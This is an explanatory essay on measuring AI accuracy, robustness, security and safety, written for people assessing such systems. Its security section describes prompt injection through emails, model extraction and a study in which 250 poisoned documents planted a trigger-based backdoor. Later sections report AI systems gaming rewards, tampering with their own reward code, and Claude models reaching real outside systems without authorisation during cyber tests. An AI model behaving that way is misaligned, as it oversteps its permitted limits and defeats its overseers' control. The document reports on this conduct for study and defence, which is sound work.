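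An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 reverses their lean, so their average is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The same shift is far too small to flip the strong feature. A classifier can exceed 95 per cent accuracy only by sometimes relying on the weak features over the strong one, which an attacker can exploit. If the strong feature is right with probability *p* and the classifier's error rate is *e*, its robust accuracy is at most *ep*/(1 − *p*). With *p* at 95 per cent, a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an accuracy and a robust accuracy of 95 per cent.

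Real image classifiers show a similar pattern. Bunzel compared robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate, depending on the image collection and type of attack. About half the comparisons used a similar design because no exact match was available, but the range was still 4 to 14 points with exact matches alone. The few robust models that did better than their counterparts were ahead by less than half a point.

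Some evidence also suggests that the loss of accuracy from making models robust can shrink or disappear. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced ordinary test error on handwritten digits. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar benefit when training data was scarce, but it faded as they added more. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes a method that improved both accuracy and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The improvement was over earlier robust models, so ordinary models may still be more accurate. On ImageNet, the average robust model was 25 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary one in 2019, and 14 points less accurate in 2024.

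Current image classifiers therefore do lose accuracy when they are made more robust, but the loss has been shrinking. Whether some of it is unavoidable depends on the data, and the proof doesn't establish that photographs or scans resemble the invented task. The size of the loss also depends on where people measure accuracy. If Zech and colleagues' network had been unable to recognise the hospital, its score of 0.931 would probably have been lower, but it would have performed no worse in Indiana.

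A buyer also has to consider how common attacks are. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiment, the robust model gives more correct answers overall than the ordinary one only if at least 23 per cent of the images are adversarial. The break-even point is about 7 per cent for the best robust model on CIFAR-10, compared with an ordinary model that is 99.5 per cent accurate but always fails under attack. It is lower if errors caused by attackers do more harm than ordinary ones.

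### Changes outside the test

A robust accuracy of 75 per cent, measured with pixel changes of up to 3 per cent, applies only to those changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust models and reports an average gap of 23.5 points between their results against one type of change and against the worst of several. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite research in which training a network on one type of blur did not protect it against other types. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that networks can also resist random noise but remain vulnerable to attack. None of these tests covers poisoned training data or a system that learns to pursue its goal in a harmful way.

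CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes robustness as continuing to operate within safe limits "even in unfamiliar settings". Testers cannot list every unfamiliar setting in advance, so test results can support a claim of robustness in this sense only to the extent that the conditions a system encounters in use resemble the ones they tested.

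## What does security protect, and how is it tested?

Testers who measure robustness decide in advance which changes to try. An attacker can try others, or can ignore the model and go after the system's stored data, such as patient records. In the handbook entry *Safety and Robustness*, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues distinguish security from safety by intent. Security deals with deliberate threats, and safety with threats that involve no malice. They add that the distinction has blurred in AI, because a system must also be protected from people if they are to be safe from it.

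### What there is to protect

Suppose a hospital adds a chat assistant built on a language model. It reads patients' emails, looks up their records and books appointments. Integrity, availability and confidentiality apply to each part of this system, including the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training).

| | Integrity fails if | Availability fails if | Confidentiality fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
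| Training data | Someone plants malicious documents in it | Someone deletes it, so the team can't retrain the model | An outsider reads the patient letters in it |
| Model weights | Someone alters the model or swaps it for another | The server that holds them goes down | A competitor copies them |
| Prompts | Text hidden in an email overrides the hospital's instructions | One user's very demanding requests slow the assistant for everyone | A user gets the assistant to reveal its private instructions |
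| Connected tools | The assistant cancels appointments on an attacker's orders | The booking system stops responding | The assistant emails a record to a stranger |
| Users' information | Someone changes a patient's list of allergies | Doctors can't open a record in an emergency | A stranger reads a patient's messages |

Availability is the easiest of the three to overlook. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues base their definition of security on Leslie's but leave out availability. They treat denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system, as a robustness problem.

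*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's classification of attacks, adds misuse as a fourth attacker goal for systems that generate text or images. Misuse means that a user gets around the limits the owner has placed on the system's output. The weights and records may all be intact and private, but the owner has lost control over what people use the system for.

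### Attacks at each stage

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker controls and knows. The main types fit into a system's life like this:

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Control of some training data | Integrity or availability |
| Model poisoning | Training or supply | Control of the model's parameters | Integrity or availability |
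| Evasion | Use | Control of an input | Integrity |
| Extraction of the model or its data | Use | The ability to send queries | Confidentiality |
| Direct prompt injection | Use | The ability to send queries | Any of the three, or misuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | Use | Control of something the model will read | Any of the three |

Researchers described data poisoning before modern AI, in 2006 for software that detects computer worms and in 2008 for spam filters. Poisoning can make a model worse in general or affect only a few chosen cases. To use a backdoor, an attacker must first tamper with the training data and later supply an input that contains the trigger. Model poisoning matters most to organisations that build on a model from another supplier, because one altered model can carry the same fault into many products.

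Evasion is the use of adversarial examples against a finished model.

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. The copy won't be exact, but it can perform about as well as the original, and the attacker can study it in private to plan other attacks. Owners can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around both measures.

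Attackers can also use queries to learn about the training data. In membership inference, they work out whether a particular person's record was in that data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, an attacker who learns that someone's record was included also learns that person's diagnosis.

Differential privacy is a defence against this attack that comes with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer adds random noise, so that including or leaving out one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that a record was or wasn't in the data can then never be more than

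e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

sure that it was. This limit is 52 per cent when ε is 0.1, 73 per cent when ε is 1 and 99.3 per cent when ε is 5. A smaller ε needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate, so developers often choose large values. The 2020 US Census release used 19.61, at which the formula guarantees almost nothing. Actual protection may be much better than the guarantee, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend also testing it by planting recognisable fake records and checking whether they show up in the model's output. Differential privacy protects the training data but gives no guarantee against copying the model.

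Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The hospital's instructions and a patient's email reach the assistant together, and nothing reliably marks the email as data rather than instructions. A similar flaw has let attackers slip commands into databases through web forms for decades. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts text in an email, document or web page that the assistant will read while working for someone else. The possible damage depends on the tools connected to the assistant. An assistant that can only summarise emails may give a false summary, but one that can also send them may leak a patient's record.

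### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent, of the public web text a model trains on. Larger models train on more text, so they would be harder to poison under that assumption.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase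 and behave normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

They measured the attack's success by adding the trigger to 300 test prompts and calculating the rise in perplexity, a score of how unpredictable the model's text is. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the score rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

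The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents were enough to poison both. Those documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. If poisoning had required 0.1 per cent of the training text, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length for the largest model.

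The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two experiments. In one, the researchers resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the second attack worked.

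The fine-tuned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models without the backdoor. An accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor, because the test questions don't contain the trigger.

The study does not show that 250 documents would compromise a product people use today. Companies train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic training of that kind. In the English-to-German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action only in certain situations might need more examples.

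The results change what a developer should require of a data filter. If a filter catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to publish about 25,000. That is a hundred times as many as without the filter, but the number doesn't increase as the training set grows.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI-based security tools, reported that its AI agents had found ways into internal systems at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, relays the details from the *Washington Post*. The agents took less than 12 hours to get in, using weaknesses in other companies' business software. Cathedral said the agents could reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed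 access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contact details and some basic user account records, but said the researchers did not reach users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

This was a failure of confidentiality. It did not affect Claude's accuracy, because nobody reached the weights and the model would have scored the same on any test before and after the attack. The attack also falls outside NIST's classification, which covers attacks that exploit how machine learning works and excludes the break-ins that conventional cybersecurity deals with. A company could therefore defend against every attack in the table above and still lose its salary records this way.

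The response reduced availability. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. It took place under an Anthropic programme that pays researchers to find weaknesses, and Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral said it kept its access to data to a minimum. Each company has a commercial interest in its account. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Post*. He considered the findings significant and thought Anthropic could have managed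 its outside software better, but he called the problem common and difficult.

### Why security has no accuracy score

If an AI system reads 95 per cent of 1,000 test scans correctly, and those scans are a fair sample of the ones a hospital will see, it should get about 95 per cent right in use. Attackers, however, don't send a fair sample of inputs. Suppose the hospital tries 1,000 known prompt injections on its assistant and 990 fail. An attacker who discovers one of the other ten can send it repeatedly and may succeed every time, so 99 per cent is not the probability that the hospital is safe. Blocking those ten would raise the score on the same test to 100 per cent, but the attacker would then look for wordings that weren't in the test.

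The rule of three doesn't help either, because it assumes the cases are independent, while an attacker learns from each failed attempt and changes the next one.

A useful test therefore lets the testers adapt too. In what Vassilev and colleagues call a white-box attack, the testers know everything about the model and its defences, so the test shows how well the system resists the best-informed attacker. In a black-box attack, they can only send queries, as most outsiders would. A system that passes only the black-box test may be secure only until attackers find out how it works.

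Some cryptographic methods have been proven secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write that widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that researchers have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. Developers therefore mostly rely on defences that appear to work in practice.

### What testers report instead

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It means little unless the testers also state how many attempts they had, how long they spent, and what they knew about the system. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

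| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

This is pass@k applied to attacks, where an attacker often needs only one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures will do better than the figures in the table.

Low success rates don't deter attackers if attempts take little effort. Yildirim mentions a hacker who reportedly used AI agents against more than 1,200 business websites over several weeks and broke into more than 100, perhaps 1 in 12.

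Testers can also estimate what a successful attack costs. Suppose a stolen record is worth £1,000 to a criminal, each attempt costs £1, and one attempt in 100 works. Each stolen record then costs £100 on average, so the attack is profitable. A defence that cuts the success rate to one in 2,000 raises the cost to £2,000, so the criminal loses money on average even though the defence can still fail. The same defence may not stop a foreign government that values the record at £10,000. The cost also falls if software gets better at making attempts.

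Estimates of the effort an attack takes also depend on what the testers count. Cathedral's figure of less than 12 hours leaves out the several days its researchers had already spent failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to Anthropic. Together, the two figures suggest that the outside software was easier to break into.

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so testers also need to report the share of legitimate requests that a system refuses. Souly and colleagues drew a similar distinction from the attacker's side, separately recording how often a backdoor worked and how the model behaved without the trigger.

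### A filter for rare malicious requests

Wrongful refusals can far outnumber blocked attacks when attacks are rare. Take an invented service that receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The formula linking precision to recall, the false positive rate and the base rate gives a precision of

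95/(95 + 9,999) = 0.9 per cent.

If the service refuses everything the filter flags, it turns away about 105 legitimate requests for each malicious one. If staff instead spend two minutes reviewing each flagged request, the service needs about 42 reviewers working eight hours a day.

A second, slower filter that checks only the flagged requests could reduce the problem. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, about 90 malicious and 100 legitimate requests would remain flagged, a precision of 47 per cent. But the mistakes would probably be related, since a nurse who asks what dose of a drug is fatal, for example, could set off both filters.

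Attackers can change two of the numbers in the formula. For example, they might cut recall from 95 to 40 per cent by rewording their requests, and the filter would then miss 60 malicious requests a day instead of five. The 9,999 false alarms would stay the same, because ordinary users have no reason to change how they write.

Attackers also control the base rate. If they sent 10,000 malicious requests in a day instead of 100, and recall stayed at 95 per cent, precision would rise from 0.9 per cent to 49 per cent, even though 500 malicious requests would get through instead of five. A team that watches only precision could mistake the start of an attack for an improvement, so it should also track how many requests the filter flags and regularly check a sample of those it lets through.

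## Can a system meet all four objectives and still be unsafe?

A team measures accuracy against labels and reliability against a specification, both made by people. If either is wrong, a system can meet all four objectives and still hurt people.

The best-known advocate of this objection is Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on software and safety since about 1980. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety and reliability are different properties and that neither guarantees the other. Something is reliable if it meets its specified requirements. Safety is the absence of accidents, which she defines as unplanned and unacceptable losses.

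### Reliable but unsafe

Leveson's main example is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a burst of false signals, which was normal for that design. The software engineers had learned from their colleagues that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed. Their program therefore switched off the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

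A defender of Leslie's definition could reply that a reliable system does what its designers *intended*, and nobody intended the lander to crash. On that reading, the example shows only that reliable parts can make an unreliable whole. Leveson's example of a chemical plant is harder to answer. The plant as a whole does what its owners intend, steadily producing the chemicals they want, but it is unsafe because it releases toxic waste into the neighbourhood.

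*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI and describes a similar problem in predictive policing. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month. District A gets 80 per cent of the patrols, so officers make 40 arrests there and 10 in district B. A model trained on these records predicts that 80 per cent of next month's arrests will be in district A. The police send their patrols accordingly, and the prediction comes true. The model is accurate, gives the same answer every time, and may be well protected against attackers. But an offender in district A is four times as likely to be arrested as one in district B, and each month's records make the imbalance look more justified.

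Dobbe also discusses a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, hit a truck crossing the highway. US investigators found that the system "was not designed to, and could not," recognise the truck. They also found that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The software worked as designed, but the driver relied on it for something it wasn't designed to do.

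### Unreliable but safe

Aviation weather models are sometimes wrong. Dobbe (2025) points out in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that this is usually acceptable because real-time measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

A hospital could guard against an unreliable AI scan reader. Suppose the reader freezes on one scan in five, but any scan without an answer after ten minutes goes straight to a radiologist. Those patients get the same care as they did before the hospital bought the reader. If the hospital then dismisses half its radiologists, the same scans may wait for weeks, and the reader becomes dangerous even though its software hasn't changed.

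A reliable system can still be unsafe. Leveson illustrates this with a gun in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. A gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert. She concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and the surroundings, and that nobody can establish it by examining the software alone.

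Leveson also writes that, of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen, none happened because the software failed to implement requirements that were correct, complete and safe. Testing can't reveal unsafe requirements, because it only checks the software against them. Her claim is hard to disprove, since almost any accident can be described as the result of a missing requirement. It also applies less well to machine learning. Nobody can write out the rules for recognising a tumour, so a system that reads scans will miss some even if its requirement, "find every tumour", is a good one. Accuracy and robustness therefore matter more for AI than for much of the software she studied, even though they aren't enough to make a system safe.

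### Does misdirected reinforcement learning belong under robustness?

Leslie's guide treats misdirected reinforcement learning, in which the highest-scoring course of action may hurt people, as a robustness problem. But a system that behaves this way is performing the wrong task well, rather than failing under harsh conditions.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) mentions a well-known case in which OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. OpenAI rewarded the agent for points, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means that a system satisfies its literal objective without achieving what its designers wanted. The review adds that it can be a matter of judgement whether a system has gamed its objective or lacked the ability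 to do better.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty rewards into three kinds. A reward can give the right goals the wrong weights, measure a goal by the wrong quantity, or cover only part of the area that matters. One of its examples of wrong weights is a traffic system that should keep journeys short and also limit acceleration, which increases carbon emissions. With invented numbers, the problem looks like this:

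| | Journey in minutes | Acceleration score | True cost (minutes + 2 × score) | Cost in the reward (minutes + 0.5 × score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 20 | 5 | 30 | 22.5 |
| Plan Y | 17 | 9 | 35 | 21.5 |

The system chooses Plan Y, although Plan X is better for the city. It makes the same choice every day, with no attacker and no unusual traffic. A weak system might never find Plan Y, so making the system more capable can make the outcome worse.

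*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) classifies failures by comparing three objectives: the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind; the design objective, which they use to build the system; and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system does. Specification gaming is a gap between the ideal and design objectives. Goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed objectives, and the paper counts it as a robustness problem.

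If a hospital robot that delivers medicine is rewarded only for deliveries per hour, it may learn to push past patients on crutches, and it will do so in every building, including the one where it trained. This is specification gaming, and testing the robot in a new ward will reveal it only if testers also record what happens to the patients. A different failure can occur if the nurses' station was always at the end of the corridor during training. The robot may learn to go to the end of the corridor, and in a ward with a different layout it will confidently deliver medicine to the wrong room. A robustness test in a second building would expose this second failure.

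Leslie's classification is therefore right for goal misgeneralization but not for specification gaming. The two failures can also occur together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes AI systems that had chances during training to game their objectives in minor ways, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Occasionally, these systems went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward.

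### A recent case

Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures. After further analysis, it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and were willing to take harmful actions to complete the task.

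The models pursued only the exercise they had been given and didn't hide what they did. A score for persistence or task completion could have counted this behaviour in their favour. But the incidents aren't a pure case of meeting all four objectives, because the models also made mistakes in reading the evidence. The specification was also faulty because it didn't state which systems the models were allowed to attack.

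Leveson's approach fits the incidents well, because the misconfiguration, the incomplete instructions and the models' recklessness were all needed to cause them. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, but it also says that a model should behave well when other protections fail. Its pre-release tests hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, and had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no permitted solution.

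### Do oversight and impact assessment answer the objection?

Leslie asks for much more than the four objectives. Besides a means of human override, he wants teams to carry out a stakeholder impact assessment when they define the problem, before launch, and after the system goes live. The assessment includes questions about whether the outcome the system optimises is fair and reflects the project's real purpose. A team that answered these questions honestly for the policing model would have to explain why it was using the model to predict arrests when it wanted to know about crime.

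This is a good defence of the guide, but the objection to the four objectives still stands, because the team finds the fault by other means. Those means can fail too. Dobbe cites research showing that human oversight can become "rubber stamping", in which staff approve whatever the system suggests and then take the blame when it goes wrong. Leslie recognises this risk and recommends training users to exercise their own judgement, but a hospital has to measure whether the training works.

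Leveson's approach defines safety as freedom from losses that stakeholders consider unacceptable, according to *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026). A team therefore can't know what counts as an accident without consulting them. Defining an accident is simple for aircraft, since everybody agrees that a crash is unacceptable. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that engineers have traditionally used Leveson's method of analysis where such agreement exists, and proposes adapting it for AI.

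*The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 333 sources and found that measurable safety gains from AI often come with new harms, sometimes to different people. For example, a camera system may protect workers at a dangerous site but depend on badly paid people elsewhere to label its training images. Consultation may reveal a disagreement about whose harm matters more without resolving it, and Coldicutt and colleagues observe that the power to decide lies outside the usual assurance frameworks.

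### Can the specification include avoiding harm?

Another reply is that the chemical plant had a poor specification. If the specification had included "release no toxic waste", a polluting plant would not count as reliable. If every specification required avoiding harm, a harmful system would always break its specification, so reliability would imply safety.

Leveson distinguishes a system's mission, such as making chemicals, from constraints on how it may achieve that mission, and her remedy is to write better safety requirements. But testers can't check a requirement as general as "cause no harm". Someone has to work out which harms are possible, and *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) suggests that people may be unable to rule out every disastrous way of achieving an objective in advance.

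*Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that engineers usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, but they can prevent whole classes of accidents by analysing hazards. A hazard, in Leveson's sense, is a state that leads to an accident if conditions are bad enough. For example, a rule that a delivery robot must slow to walking pace within two metres of a person covers many kinds of collision, including ones nobody has imagined.

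Constraints can also limit the damage when a system is wrong. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities who used a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt. Better accuracy would have helped, but Dobbe argues that the designers should also have considered what a false accusation does to a family. They could then have required a proper way to contest it.

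A broader specification works against harms that people can foresee and express as limits on the system's behaviour. It works less well when those limits conflict. Train doors, for instance, must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether Leveson's method will be as useful for AI as it has been elsewhere, and warns that people may assume a system is safe because it passed the analysis.

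### Setting thresholds by harm

To decide whether to use a system, a team has to turn its test results into a yes or no. Dobbe argues that safety goals make sense only for the whole system, and that the team should derive the requirements for the AI model from those goals.

Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, and 100 of them show tumours. It decides that no more than five tumours a year may slip past both the scan reader and the radiologists who later check the scans marked "clear". The recall it must demand from the reader depends on how good that check is:

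| Share of the reader's misses that radiologists find | Misses the reader is allowed | Recall required |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 75% |
| 50% | 10 | 90% |
| None | 5 | 95% |

If the radiologists begin to trust the reader and stop looking carefully, a reader with 90 per cent recall goes from acceptable to unacceptable.

A hospital shouldn't average an AI system's results across the four objectives, because excellent accuracy doesn't make up for a server that anyone can break into. Each objective needs its own minimum. Meeting one minimum can make another harder to reach. For example, image classifiers lose accuracy when developers make them more robust. Leveson gives the mechanical example of a stronger pressure tank, which bursts less often but does more damage when it does.

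A stricter filter creates a similar conflict. Say the hospital also runs an assistant that answers 10,000 questions about medicines a month, of which 20 are attempts to get harmful information.

| | Harmful requests that get through | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter (catches 90%, wrongly refuses 1%) | 2 | 100 |
| Strict filter (catches 99%, wrongly refuses 8%) | 0.2 | 798 |

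The strict filter turns away about 390 more patients for each extra harmful request it stops. Refusals can be dangerous too, since a patient who gets no answer may guess a dose. If one refused patient in 1,000 is injured this way, the extra refusals cause about 0.7 injuries a month. If half the harmful requests that get through lead to an injury, the strict filter prevents 0.9 injuries a month. These estimates are too rough to show which filter is safer.

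Having a pharmacist review everything the strict filter refuses could help more than adjusting the filter's threshold. At three minutes per refusal, the review would take about 41 hours a month.

### A worked assurance case

An assurance case brings the evidence together. In the Council of Europe proposal, Leslie and colleagues describe three stages. A team first reflects on its goals and the properties they require, then builds those properties into the system, and finally justifies its claims with evidence. The international standard for assurance cases also calls for explicit assumptions, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022).

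The goal has to include the setting. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) gives the example of a control system that is "acceptably safe to operate" in a stated role and context. For the scan reader, the goal might be: "The reader is acceptably safe for sorting chest X-rays at this hospital, where radiologists check every scan marked clear within two days." A short case for it, with invented evidence, could look like this:

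| Property | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Recall is at least 90% | The reader found 190 of 200 known tumours | The test tumours are as hard to see as those in new patients |
| Reliability | A scan gets the same answer each time | Two readings of 1,000 scans gave identical answers | The supplier doesn't change the software unannounced |
| Robustness | Recall is at least 90% on both of the hospital's scanners | A separate test on each scanner | The hospital doesn't add a third model |
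| Security | Outsiders can't change the results | An independent analyst tried to break in and to fool the reader with altered scans | Attackers have no better methods than the analyst |
| Safe use | Radiologists find at least half of the tumours the reader misses | They found 35 of 50 missed tumours that the hospital had mixed in with clear scans | They are as careful on ordinary days |

The argument is the reasoning that connects these rows to the goal. With 100 tumours a year, a recall of 90 per cent leaves ten misses. If radiologists find half of those, five remain, which is the hospital's limit. This calculation assumes that recall stays the same from day to day, on either scanner and under attack, and the other claims give reasons to think it will.

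Leslie and colleagues tell teams to ask whether their claims, taken together, are sufficient for the goal. Without the last row, the claims here would not be. The system would meet all four objectives, but ten patients a year could still go home with an undetected tumour. The proposal has no property called "safe use". The closest is sustainability, which covers long-term impact, monitoring for change and the involvement of the people affected.

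A safety case can also be well written but poorly understood. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that time pressure and AI-generated documents are making it less likely that anyone understands a given safety case. They propose that the decision-maker write a statement of what they do and don't understand, backed by tests of whether they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. In such a test, the hospital's director might have to predict how the number of missed tumours would change if the radiologists fell behind.

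Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and found that it led them to change the system's design as well as the paperwork. They haven't yet given the tests to real decision-makers. They also found that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the AI model it builds on, but developers of the most advanced models don't currently provide one to customers.
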